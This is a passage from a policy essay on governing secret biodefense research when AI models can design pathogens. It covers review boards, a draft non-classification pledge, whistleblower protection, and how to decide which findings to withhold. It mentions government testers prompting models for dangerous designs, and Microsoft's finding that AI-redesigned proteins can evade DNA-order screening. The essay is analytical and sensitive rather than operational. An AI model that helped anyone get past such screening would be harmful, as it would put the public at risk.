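Congress may reopen the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes responsibilities spread across dozens of agencies with little central coordination, and recommends a single agency. A bill introduced in 2026 would require the White House to plan how to consolidate those responsibilities. A new agency would be a good place for an independent board, provided the agency did not also run the laboratories.

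### Building a board that outsiders would believe

Tucker's interagency board would have included the State Department, which has no biodefense laboratory to protect. That is better than departments reviewing themselves, but every member would still work for the same president. Tucker conceded that officials can collude or act in bad faith, especially in secret. A board whose members served fixed terms and mostly came from outside government would be harder to pressure.

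The review board would need people who understand vaccines, laboratory safety, treaty law and intelligence. For AI projects, it would also need someone who can evaluate a model's output. The specialties listed for the new US review body include cybersecurity but not AI or computational biology, although the body may add others. Few people know threat characterization well without having worked in it or received funding for it, so a strict rule on conflicts of interest could leave the board short of expertise. One solution is to let people with these conflicts advise but not vote.

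All voting members need security clearances, because otherwise the agency can keep a project from them by classifying it. But clearances also give the government power over them, since it can withdraw a troublesome member's clearance and can prosecute one who explains a secret decision in public. A law could protect members by requiring the government to justify any withdrawal to the legislature, and by letting them report a dissent to the committee that oversees intelligence.

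The hardest choice is whether to give the review board the power to stop work. If the board can only advise, an agency in a hurry can ignore it, but few governments would give a panel of scientists the final word on national defense. A reasonable compromise is to withhold a project's funding until the board approves it, and to let only the head of government overrule the board, in writing. The board would then publish the number of times it had been overruled.

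A newer problem is that review can start too late. Under the US policy, it starts when scientists plan to create or modify an agent. This rule is easy to administer and catches the step that matters most under the treaty, but by then the model has already produced its list of candidate designs. The board could not review every run of a model, because a single study can produce hundreds of thousands of candidates. It could instead approve the question, the training data and the plan for storing the results before modelling begins. The team would return to the board before changing any of these or building one of the designs. Low-risk modelling, such as forecasting which flu strain will spread next winter, would only need to be registered.

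An agency can bypass any board by never submitting its worst project. Auditors can make this harder by checking the program's budget and computing bills against the register. Tucker also wanted confidential reporting channels and legal protection for scientists who expose forbidden work, including those in top-secret laboratories. These measures may be the best safeguard when the modelling team is small, because only a few colleagues would know about the project.

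The board should publish a summary of each decision, even if it is only two sentences long. The Congressional Research Service notes a suggestion that, where the research has to stay secret, outsiders could at least review the process for choosing it. The summaries would let outsiders see whether the board ever refuses anything, and the country could include them in its CBM return.

### Foreign members and the CISSM proposal

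Domestic members, however independent, may do little to reassure a foreign government. An American board could easily give a British member security clearance, but this would reassure Britain more than China. A Chinese member would be far more persuasive to China but would also learn where American defenses are weak. An expert from a neutral country could audit the board's records and voting without seeing the technical details. This would be less convincing, but a government might accept it.

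The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), which published Okutani's paper, developed a more ambitious plan. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007), John Steinbruner, Elisa Harris and colleagues proposed mandatory review for every laboratory that does dangerous research, including government biodefense laboratories. Local committees would review most projects, a national authority would review the more worrying ones, and an international body would have to approve the small class of "extreme concern", such as work with smallpox or experiments that make an already dangerous pathogen much worse. Scientists and facilities would need licenses, and independent experts would judge each project before it began.

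International review of smallpox research is a partial precedent. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to hold the virus, and a World Health Organization expert committee reviews the research they propose to do with it. So rivals can accept international review of extremely dangerous work. But both countries hold the virus openly, and the arrangement covers only one disease. The CISSM plan would require governments to submit projects that they now keep secret even from most of their own officials, and no government has adopted it for its biodefense program. The plan's categories also describe work with pathogens, so someone would have to decide how to classify a model that only designs them.

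Okutani asks whether a country with advanced capabilities and a past weapons program can credibly do secret biodefense work at all. The CISSM plan would at least let such a country withhold technical details from the public without hiding the whole project from other governments. Its international tier might be worth trying first on a few experiments that hardly any government wants to do, where losing secrecy would do the least harm.

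### One proposal, from application to published summary

In the earlier example, a country's health ministry uses a model to keep a vaccine up to date. Last year its laboratory made nine protein fragments. Now the team wants to make a whole virus with the changes the model ranks highest, because fragments cannot show how well the vaccine protects against a real infection. The country has a nine-member board, with five members from outside government, that controls the project's money and can be overruled only by the prime minister.

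The project leader applies in January, explaining that the manufacturer must decide by September whether to change the vaccine and that the decision depends on the project's result. The project leader also explains why fragments are not enough, who will handle the virus, who can open the model's ranked list, and what the team will do if the vaccine fails. The board's staff check the budget against the work described and send the application to the full board because the virus might evade a vaccine.

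The board meets in a secure room in February. A vaccine scientist argues that only a whole virus will give a reliable answer. The modelling expert objects that nobody has checked the model's rankings against variants that later appeared in nature, so the team could be making a dangerous virus to test a poor prediction. An intelligence official has seen no sign that anyone else is making one. The foreign ministry's lawyer thinks the experiment is legal, but expects a bad reaction abroad to the first whole virus the program has made.

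The board votes six to three to refuse tests on the whole virus and approve two safer steps. The team will first test the model on past variants. If the model does well, the laboratory will try the highest-ranked changes on a stand-in that cannot reproduce. The team may reapply if the results are unclear or new intelligence arrives. Until then, the ranked list stays on one secure machine, and the board sees the log of who opens it. The ministry considers appealing to the prime minister but decides it can still meet the September deadline.

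In June, the tests show that the vaccine works poorly against one combination of changes. The conditions of approval require the team to pause and tell the board within 24 hours, the same deadline the US policy sets for research that unexpectedly becomes dangerous. The board lets the ministry give the manufacturer what it needs to update the vaccine, and classifies the details of the combination.

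The board publishes its summary in December: "The ministry proposed to make a modified virus to test a vaccine. The board refused and approved tests on a substitute that cannot reproduce. The manufacturer has updated the vaccine as a result." The annual figures show 31 modelling projects on the register, six full reviews, one refusal and no overrides.

A foreign analyst will probably find the refusal more interesting than the five approvals, but a government could stage a refusal. The updated vaccine is better evidence because foreign scientists can buy a dose and test it.

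## A pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents

In the vaccine example, the review board published its decision but classified the combination of changes that defeats the vaccine. A pledge not to classify work on AI-designed agents might forbid or allow this, depending on the wording. A promise of "no secret work" could mean that a government will publish everything, or only that it will admit which projects exist.

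### Three versions of the promise

The pledge could take at least three forms:

- No secret making. The government will not make an AI-designed agent in a classified project. Its scientists may still design one in secret if the design stays on a computer.
- No secret design either. The government will not classify any project that uses a model to propose a more harmful agent, even if nobody ever builds it.
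- Secrecy by exception. The government may classify either kind of work, but it must justify each case and declare that the project exists.

These promises cover projects, and a government can set separate rules for results. As Rosenberg recounts in *Defending Against Biodefence* (2003), the Defense Department's 1989 policy kept all work in its biodefense program unclassified but let officials classify results that exposed military vulnerabilities. Under that rule, the board could keep the combination secret, but not the fact that a laboratory had tested the vaccine.

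No government or organization appears to have formally proposed any of the three for AI-designed agents. The closest promise about AI comes from scientists who use it to design proteins. According to *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*, they pledged to disclose the risks of their work, report concerning practices and buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Their pledge does not bind the governments that decide what to classify.

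Older proposals about biodefense in general come closer to such a pledge. Tucker wanted openness to be the "default condition", and an agency that wanted to classify a project would have to justify doing so and explain why it did the experiments. Steinbruner's *The Protective Oversight of Highly Consequential Biological Research* comes nearest to a ban on secret design, because it would put all threat assessment under public health authorities and transparency rules.

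The proposals closest to a ban on making agents in secret go further and would rule out making them at all. One is Tucker's proposal for a presidential renunciation. Another is a draft code of conduct that nine non-governmental organizations released in November 2002 and that Rosenberg reprints. States that adopted it would disavow building novel agents for threat assessment, even agents that differ from existing ones by a single gene. They would also disavow secrecy about the types and locations of their biodefense work, though they could keep results confidential.

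The argument predates the BWC. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (1970) asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, whether the United States could do all its defensive research openly. In a paper that July, Meselson argued that any secret research would damage belief in President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, because nobody could dispel the suspicion that a secret laboratory was developing them. He also considered the best argument for secret work on new agents, that without it defenders might never learn that an agent could get past a gas mask. He replied that if an attack seemed at all likely, the country could prepare protective suits and filtered shelters anyway. This is a good answer for suits and filters, which stop almost any agent, but a weaker one for vaccines, which have to match their target.

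AI makes the ban on secret design harder to keep than it would have been in 1989. At that time, a laboratory could describe an experiment in general terms without revealing the result, because a reader would have to repeat the work to get it. Now anyone who knows what a model was asked and has the same software may get much the same list in an afternoon. A ban on secret making is simpler, but it doesn't cover design, which rivals can no longer observe. Secrecy by exception seems the most workable of the three, if the exceptions stay rare.

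### Restraint without a bargain

Each version is a form of unilateral restraint, in which a government gives something up without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Tucker thought the United States would lose little by making the renunciation he proposed.

The main precedent is Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, which he made over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Okutani's *Structuring Biodefense* (2007), a strategic review had concluded that the weapons served no useful military mission and that their spread threatened the United States. The country destroyed its stockpile, and the Army continued its medical research as unclassified work.

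This openness worked well in the United States. The Army's main biodefense laboratory published a few dozen papers a year around 1970 and about 100 a year in the 1980s, and Okutani notes that foreign scientists came to work there. But it did not win over the Soviet Union, which began to modernize its weapons program in 1973, a year after signing the BWC, and founded Biopreparat to run much of it. Nixon had also given up weapons that his civilian advisers considered useless, whereas a government that values its secret design work would give up more by pledging not to classify it.

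A pledge not to classify this work might affect few projects. Gerald Epstein, a security specialist, told Congress in 2007 that classified research was a much smaller part of US biodefense than many people suspected, but would be among the most controversial (quoted in Aftergood, *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research*, 2007). Okutani found the same pattern at NBACC, the Homeland Security center. Its planners originally intended to classify everything, but by 2007 it classified only a small number of its 35 to 50 projects a year, when they drew on intelligence or revealed a serious vulnerability. The pledge would affect exactly these projects, which agencies would fight hardest to keep secret.

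### The projects revealed in 2001

Supporters of openness rely heavily on the example of three American projects that Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (2001), a week before the September 11 attacks.

The plan to test the American vaccine against a copied Russian strain of anthrax was part of Project Jefferson. A scientific journal had reported on the strain in 1997, and the United States asked Russia for a sample. While the United States waited, its Defense Intelligence Agency began to study how to make the strain. The Pentagon said work on making it had not started when the press reported the plan.

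Project Clear Vision produced the CIA's bomblet. The agency feared that the Soviet original was for sale and tried to buy one. When that failed, it had a model built and tested how well the model dispersed its contents. People questioned the project's legality three times between mid-1999 and early 2001, according to Rosenberg, but the CIA's lawyers approved it.

In Project Bacchus, the Defense Department built a mock production plant in Nevada that made only harmless substitutes for a biological agent. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that officials wanted to learn how easily someone else could build such a plant and whether it would give off signs that could reveal it.

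The government argued that all three were legal because their purpose was protective. At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), the spokesperson Victoria Clarke said that all of the work was "consistent with U.S. treaty obligations" and had gone through legal reviews and congressional briefings. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the U.S. arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation".

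The critics relied on the stricter reading of Article I, under which even a protective purpose cannot justify weapons or delivery equipment. Rosenberg argues that the phrase "designed to use", applied to equipment for using agents for hostile purposes, cannot refer to the owner's intent. The negotiators feared that a country under pressure in a war might use whatever it had, regardless of its original reason for having it. CIA officials answered that a bomblet without a fuse was not a working weapon.

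The critics are most persuasive about Clear Vision, which copied a weapon. Jefferson is easier to defend, since testing a vaccine is a protective purpose. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) reports that a senior Russian official nevertheless said that developing a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban. The strain was Russian, which made the objection awkward. Bacchus involved no dangerous agent.

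Leaving the projects out of the CBM returns was awkward because the United States had long held up its returns as a model for other countries. Tucker read the administration's defense of the omissions as implying that the returns covered only the Defense Department's official program and not the CIA or other agencies. If other governments adopted that reading, any of them could leave a project off its return by moving the work to another ministry.

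It is hard to show that the omissions did the United States much harm. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefense, but European governments said nothing in public. Rosenberg reports that allies were privately angry but kept quiet out of sympathy after September 11. James Leonard, who had led the US delegation in the treaty negotiations, thought that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless another country raises them for its own reasons.

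However, the secrecy doesn't seem to have achieved much either. Rosenberg notes that after the story appeared, the Pentagon said no critical information had been lost. If so, the government could have declared the projects from the start.

### A draft pledge

A pledge limited to AI-designed agents would have missed two of these projects even if their staff had used AI, because one was about a bomblet and the other about a factory. A workable text has to cover production and delivery as well. It might read:

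- We will declare the existence, purpose and location of every project that uses an AI model to propose a more harmful pathogen or toxin, that makes one, or that studies how to produce or spread one.
- We may classify details or results that would expose a specific weakness or an intelligence source. The agency must justify this in writing to the independent review board, and the classification ends after two years unless the board renews it.
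- This pledge covers every government body, including the intelligence agencies. It also covers anyone who does such work with our money, at our request or for our use, at home or abroad.
- In an emergency, the head of government may delay a declaration by up to 90 days, but must inform the board and the legislature's intelligence committee within a week.
- We will not dismiss, prosecute or withdraw the clearance of anyone who reports an undeclared project to the board or the committee.

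Whether the opening clause applies depends on what scientists ask a model to do rather than what it produces, because nobody knows in advance which of its designs would work. The vaccine project would count because its team asks which changes would defeat the vaccine, but a forecast of next winter's flu would not.

An agency could still try to evade the pledge by having a scientist slightly alter a design produced by an AI model and claim it as human work. As AI becomes routine in biology, the distinction between human and AI design will mean less. A government could avoid this dispute by extending the pledge to every project to design a more harmful agent, with or without AI.

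The pledge must also define when making begins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists DNA synthesis companies, cloud laboratories and benchtop synthesis machines among the points where a digital design can become physical material. Making should therefore begin when someone places the order or starts the machine. If it began only when the agent was finished, a program could stop one step before that and avoid declaring its work.

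Contractors matter because governments hire them for this kind of work, as the CIA did for Clear Vision. AI companies are harder to cover. The Belfer Center describes their safety policies as useful but not standardized, and says the United States has no comprehensive federal system for outside audits or incident reporting. The pledge can stop a government from asking an AI company to do what the government's own laboratories have promised not to do, but it can't regulate what these companies do for themselves.

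The pledge should name the intelligence agencies because officials have looked for gaps of this kind before. Rosenberg quotes a report on a meeting of American and British defense officials in 2000. According to the report, some treaties, including the BWC, did not apply to the US Departments of Justice and Energy. The report recommended that if the Pentagon was barred from pursuing a promising technology, it should make an agreement with one of those departments.

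If people start dying of an unfamiliar virus that may be engineered, scientists will need to model it at once, and publishing their early guesses could help the attacker or start a panic. But emergencies are the easiest exception to abuse, because a government can describe almost any threat as one. The time limit on secrecy therefore matters more than the definition of an emergency, and the government should declare the work afterwards even if the alarm proves false.

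### Protecting the people who report

Most of these clauses would mean little without the last one. Tucker wanted to protect scientists who report forbidden work, and also to have them sign a code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, that would require them to report it. A duty to report helps nervous employees because they can say that staying silent would have broken the rules.

The channel for reporting concerns has to lead outside the agency. A scientist at the CIA's contractor who doubted that Clear Vision was legal would have gained little from asking the lawyers who had approved it. The review board is a better place to start because it can check its register of declared projects the same day. The legislature's committee is a second route if the board does nothing.

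Retaliation in secret work is often subtle. An agency can end a person's career without firing them by withdrawing their clearance and calling it a routine security decision. The agency should have to prove that it would have done the same even if the person had reported nothing. The protection should also cover contractors, employees of AI companies and the technicians who run the computers, since they may notice an undeclared project before any biologist does.

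Going to the press is harder to allow. If the board and the committee have both ignored a complaint for, say, six months, a government could reasonably protect someone who then reveals that the project exists, but it should not protect anyone who publishes the designs.

### Hard cases

Suppose a spy reports, from a stolen file, that an enemy has used AI to design a virus that evades a vaccine, and the defenders want to make a copy and test it. Tucker's exception for pathogens that another country has already engineered may not apply, because the file does not prove that anyone has made the virus. If nobody has, the defenders would be the first to make it. The board should ask for evidence that the virus exists, and until then approve only tests on harmless fragments. It should also remember that such reports can be very wrong. Okutani quotes an American estimate from 1944 that it was "safe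 to assume" that Germany had developed more advanced anthrax bombs, but Germany had no program.

Declaring the project could also expose the spy, since the enemy may wonder why another country is suddenly interested in that virus. The draft would let the government withhold the virus's name and declare only that it is testing a vaccine against a possible new variant. This is safest for a country that tests many variants every year, because one more will not stand out. If the vaccine is the only one the country has ever tested, the board may have to accept a delay.

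A strict ban on secret design would also stop government testers from classifying dangerous designs that their safety tests produce. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluate the most advanced biological design tools. Testers may ask a commercial model for something dangerous to see whether it complies. If it does, they will have an AI-designed agent on file.

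Under the draft, the government would declare the test, the kind of ability it measured and whether anyone built the designs, but would keep the designs secret. It could delay naming a model that failed until the developer had fixed it. Declaring the tests would be useful because classified evidence makes biological and chemical risks harder to assess, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. Testers who wanted to build a design to see whether it worked would need the board's approval, because that would be threat characterization.

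Trade secrecy may be the easiest way around the pledge. A ministry could hire a company to design possible threats, the company could treat its model's output as a trade secret, and the minister could truthfully say that nothing is classified. The draft prevents this by covering any work done for the government's use. The company could still protect its model and manufacturing methods, and the government could restrict access to sensitive files without classifying them. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes early research at two Hamburg universities on how to monitor industrial biology without revealing confidential details, but that research is about production and would not help anyone inspect a design on a server.

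The pledge would not cover work that a company pays for itself. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds that US oversight mostly covers federally funded research, so the government may not know about such work. Fixing that would require a law that applies to private laboratories.

### When nobody can see the breach

A government that breaks the pledge will do it in secret, so other countries may never find out. The National Academies recount that Russia did not acknowledge the Soviet biological weapons program until 1992, under President Yeltsin. A few modelers with a rented server would be much easier to hide than that program was.

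Insiders have exposed secret programs, but it took them years. Officials described the three American projects to journalists, and defectors revealed much of the Soviet program. AI also reduces the number of people who know about such work. A project that once needed fifty scientists may need five, with AI agents doing much of the rest.

The pledge does make it easier for those five people to recognize a breach. Without it, a scientist who suspects wrongdoing has to judge whether a project is defensive, and the agency's lawyers will probably say it is. Under the pledge, the scientist only has to find out whether the project is on the register.

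A pledge has little legal force by itself. *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that US law makes it a crime to turn biology into a weapon or to hold highly dangerous material without a peaceful, protective or research purpose. An official who hid a defensive project would break the pledge but probably not that law. Congress could give the pledge legal force by forbidding agencies to spend money on undeclared projects. Accountants and contracting officers would then have to refuse payment or risk breaking the law, and the next president would find the pledge harder to drop.

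The last reply is that a government caught breaking an explicit promise would suffer politically. The muted reaction in 2001 suggests that the damage might be small, though the government could at least argue then that its work was legal. An undeclared project would plainly contradict the pledge, but other countries may still do little about it. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes the BWC as "incapable of dealing with suspicions about compliance by its most powerful members".

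A government caught breaking the pledge would probably face worse consequences at home than abroad, because legislators can cut a program's budget and voters can punish a lie. That makes the pledge more believable from a country with a free press and an independent legislature. If Russia or China made the same promise, foreign governments would have much less reason to expect a breach to become public, and would want to check for themselves.

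## Deciding what to withhold

A foreign government that wants to check a biodefense program for itself will ask for some of the details that the program has the best reasons to hide. In the vaccine example, the review board classified the combination of changes that defeats the vaccine, which was a fairly easy decision. Many other decisions are harder, and the government running the program needs a method for making them that it can explain to people who will never see the information.

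The case for secrecy is strongest when research finds a gap in a defense that people already rely on. Vaccines, detectors and the software that DNA companies use to screen orders all work by recognizing a threat, so an attacker can learn what to use from a study of what they miss. The attacker needs only one gap and can skip the testing that found it, which may have taken a good laboratory years. Defenders have to close the gap for everybody, which for a vaccine means designing, testing and manufacturing a new one while people remain exposed. And nobody can recall dangerous biological data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out.

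Terrorists read scientific literature. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax program in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a crude laboratory, but the large-scale attack it planned never happened.

In the same year, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount the ensuing debate in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Some experts feared that the same change would let smallpox evade its vaccine, and thought the mousepox study should not have been published. Others thought the study had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs.

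Secrecy can also delay the correction of mistakes. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this also limited the number of laboratories that could look for one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that existing antitoxins did neutralize the toxin. Secrecy also makes the field harder for newcomers to understand. One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* recalled finding it "surprisingly difficult even to define the problem".

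### What each kind of information gives away

A single project produces several kinds of information, and a government can decide about each one separately.

| Information | What an attacker gains | What a worried rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| The program's existence | Almost nothing | One suspicion fewer, since an undeclared program looks worse than a declared one |
| Its aims | A hint of what the government fears | A claim to compare with budgets, staff and later behavior |
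| A defensive gap | A target, until someone closes the gap | Some evidence that the program works on defense, but also a target |
| A method | A shortcut that may work for many agents | Evidence of what the program could do, whatever its purpose |
| A design | The most direct help, though someone must still make the agent | Very little, since a vaccine team and a weapons team could hold the same file |

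Designs are the most dangerous item in the table and among the least reassuring, so a government can withhold them without losing much trust. It can usually declare a program's existence and aims without helping anyone attack it. Reassurance and security conflict mainly over gaps and methods, because both a rival and an attacker would learn a lot from seeing which weaknesses a program studies and whether it then repairs them.

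Even the top rows have exceptions. Lewis and colleagues note that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1920s, Japan inferred that the weapons were useful and began to develop them. Al-Qaeda later decided to try bioterrorism partly because Americans were worried about it. A government that describes its aims should therefore avoid publicly ranking the threats it fears.

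The value of a gap or method to an attacker also depends on how capable the attacker is. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. A superpower's weapons laboratory would probably find the gap anyway, and a lone amateur couldn't exploit it. The main concern is attackers in between, such as a state with a modest program or a group with a few trained biologists.

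Withholding a paper helps only against attackers who could use it but couldn't work out its findings themselves. AI probably shifts this group toward weaker attackers. With a model's help, some groups can now use a paper they couldn't have followed before, while some that once needed the paper can work out the findings on their own. Secrecy therefore becomes less useful against capable states and more useful against everyone else. Officials who consider only their main rival may miss this change.

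### RAND's 26 questions

Most institutions have no procedure for deciding what to withhold. Atanda and colleagues wrote one for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at RAND, a US research organization. It consists of two forms with 26 questions in total. To develop it, they reviewed the literature, consulted RAND's experts and tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND's own projects.

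A project leader completes the first form, which has ten questions and takes less than half an hour, while writing the proposal. It asks:

- whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create another example of a known type, or make an existing one worse (a "no" lets the team skip the follow-up questions);
- what the worrying information would be;
- what kinds of harm it might cause;
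- who could exploit it;
- how severe the harm would probably be;
- what the team will do to reduce the risk;
- how the team plans to share its results;
- what good the information could do, both against the same harm and in unrelated fields, and what the world would lose if nobody did the work or saw the results.

If the organization's leaders approve the project, the team fills in the second form within eight weeks of starting and before the project's halfway point. Its 16 questions take about an hour. The first six cover the hazard in more detail, including how new the information is and how easily others could obtain it. In the next four, the team scores the likelihood of the risks from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). The last six cover the world's ability to cope: whether export controls apply, how well anyone could prevent misuse or reduce its effects, how early they would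 notice it, and whether they could trace it to the person responsible. If scientists don't know, they can answer "I don't know", and the leaders then look into the question.

The vaccine team would answer "yes" to the opening question. The worrying information is the combination of changes that defeats the vaccine. The harm is an outbreak among people who think they are protected, and the most likely culprit is a state that can engineer viruses but has not studied this vaccine. The main benefit is that the manufacturer can update the vaccine. However, the team could not have named the combination in its proposal, because it discovered the combination only in June. The procedure therefore requires every team to repeat both forms at the end of the project, before it publishes.

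The organization's leaders then turn the answers into a decision. They average the likelihood scores, do the same for scores of impact (from negligible to catastrophic), adjust both, and look up the pair in a grid of five rows by five columns. The grid has four outcomes:

- Low risk: go ahead and publish normally.
- Intermediate risk: go ahead, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as the method or sensitive data.
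- High risk: go ahead, but share the results only with selected people who need them.
- Critical risk: do not do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for example, falls into the intermediate group. The leaders treat the grid as advice and also weigh the written answers and the benefits. In difficult cases they can convene a panel that includes outside experts, but the leaders still make the final decision.

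The procedure is quick, and it starts before the research does, so a team can still change its plans. A government would have to adapt it in two ways. RAND's leaders judge their own organization's work, so a biodefense program should give that role to its independent review board. The forms cover general benefits to science and policy, so the board would need to add a question about what a rival would conclude from seeing the information, or from learning later that the program had hidden it.

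Sharing results only with people who need them may be hard. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it.

The grid also works worst for very unlikely, very harmful events, which are mainly what biodefense deals with. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance both get the lowest likelihood score, although the second is a hundred times larger. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest calculating expected harm directly for such events.

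### A calculation with invented numbers

The simplest version of that calculation is to publish when the value of reassurance plus the value of faster repair exceeds the added chance of misuse multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Suppose a program discovers an agent that a widely used detector misses. All numbers here are invented. An attack through this gap would do 1,000 units of harm, and a year of public exposure would raise the chance of one by 0.5 percentage points. Publication would therefore add 5 units of expected harm (0.005 × 1,000). Officials value the benefits of publication at 3 units, 1 for reassuring other states and 2 for repairing the detector sooner. The expected harm is greater than the benefits, so they should withhold the finding.

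If engineers can close the gap in a month, the exposure lasts a twelfth as long and the expected harm falls to about 0.4. The officials should then publish, even if publication doesn't speed up the repair, because the benefit of reassurance alone is greater than 0.4. With these numbers, the harm and benefit of publishing are equal when the repair takes just over seven months, so the officials could make the right decision without knowing the exact repair time.

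They are less likely to know the other inputs well, and modest changes in any of them can reverse the answer:

| Invented case | Added chance of misuse (percentage points) | Expected cost | Benefits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays open for a year | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Withhold |
| Engineers close it in a month | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3 | Publish |
| It stays open for a year, but most attackers already know about it | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Publish |
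| It stays open for a year, and more groups could use it than officials assumed | 2 | 20 | 3 | Withhold |
| It stays open for a year, but openness persuades a rival to cancel a program | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | Publish |

Errors in the estimates of chance and harm multiply. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true expected harm from the year's exposure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 20.

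Experts will also disagree, and a majority vote can mislead. Suppose two of three advisers think that publication adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and the third thinks it adds 1.6. The first two would publish. But the average is 0.6, an expected harm of 6 units, so the officials should withhold unless they have a reason to trust the third adviser less. They should first find out what the third adviser knows.

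The arithmetic is still useful when the inputs are this poor, because it shows which disagreement matters. If everyone accepts the estimates of harm and benefit but disputes the repair time, the officials should ask an engineer. The arithmetic also makes bad arguments harder to slip in, such as the common one that secrecy is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, since every group could say it about every other, and would have researchers ask what they want their whole field to do.

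The rule doesn't account for the fact that a government can later publish what it withholds now, but can't take back what it has published. When the cases for publishing and withholding are about equally strong, it should withhold, but with an expiry date like the one in the draft pledge. Without an expiry date, a temporary secret easily becomes permanent, because no official gets into trouble for keeping it.

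The board should make the estimates, not the program. A program that finds an embarrassing gap has an interest in overstating the risk of publication. It also has little reason to value the reassurance that publication provides, which mostly benefits the foreign ministry and people abroad. The board should also make separate estimates for each kind of information. Revealing that the detector study exists might do 0.01 units of harm, while naming the missed agent might do 5, and a single decision about the whole report would withhold both.

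Publishing a weakness speeds up its repair much more in some fields than in others. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and update every user automatically, so disclosure usually helps defenders. Other weaknesses have no cheap fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and said that the only complete solution was to replace the whole lock system. Some viruses are even harder to defend against; scientists have tried for decades to make an HIV vaccine, for example, without success. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against applying the habits of computer security to other fields. Two disputes over publication show what happens when a weakness is easy to fix and when it is not.

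### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The US government had funded both projects, and the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In November the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out the details. The government agreed in December. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (2012), the journals were willing to comply if someone created a way for scientists who needed the details to get them.

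Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the withheld information only with those who needed it. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that 22 experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 unanimously agreed that such a system could not be ready quickly. National and international laws on sharing the information were too complicated. Most of the group therefore preferred to publish everything after a delay. Paul Keim, who chaired the US NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, disagreed.

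In March the NSABB reviewed revised versions of the papers, heard a classified briefing and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and that the data could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority called Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance systems were good enough to use it. Under the rule above, the two sides disagreed about both the added chance of misuse and the value to defenders, and neither side could measure them.

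The majority also feared that secrecy would lead other countries to cooperate less on pandemic flu, because they would see the United States as withholding information that could protect their people.

The dispute started too late for secrecy to work well. By the time the NSABB gave its first advice, Fouchier had announced the main result, and the attempt to withhold the rest made the work famous. *The New York Times* ran an editorial headed "An Engineered Doomsday". Lewis and colleagues warn that bad actors learn from a public fight over secrecy which approaches experts find most dangerous. The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export license before sending his paper abroad, and granted it within days of his request. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May, nearly eight months after the conference in Malta.

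The majority and minority did agree that there was a "critical need" for a way to give sensitive results to legitimate users. More than 13 years later, *Science* endorsed a way to do this.

### Microsoft's finding about DNA orders

In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins to evade the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. They told a small group of people and spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers on a fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the company modelled this approach on computer security, where researchers keep a newly discovered flaw secret until a patch is available. *Science* published the results on 2 October 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

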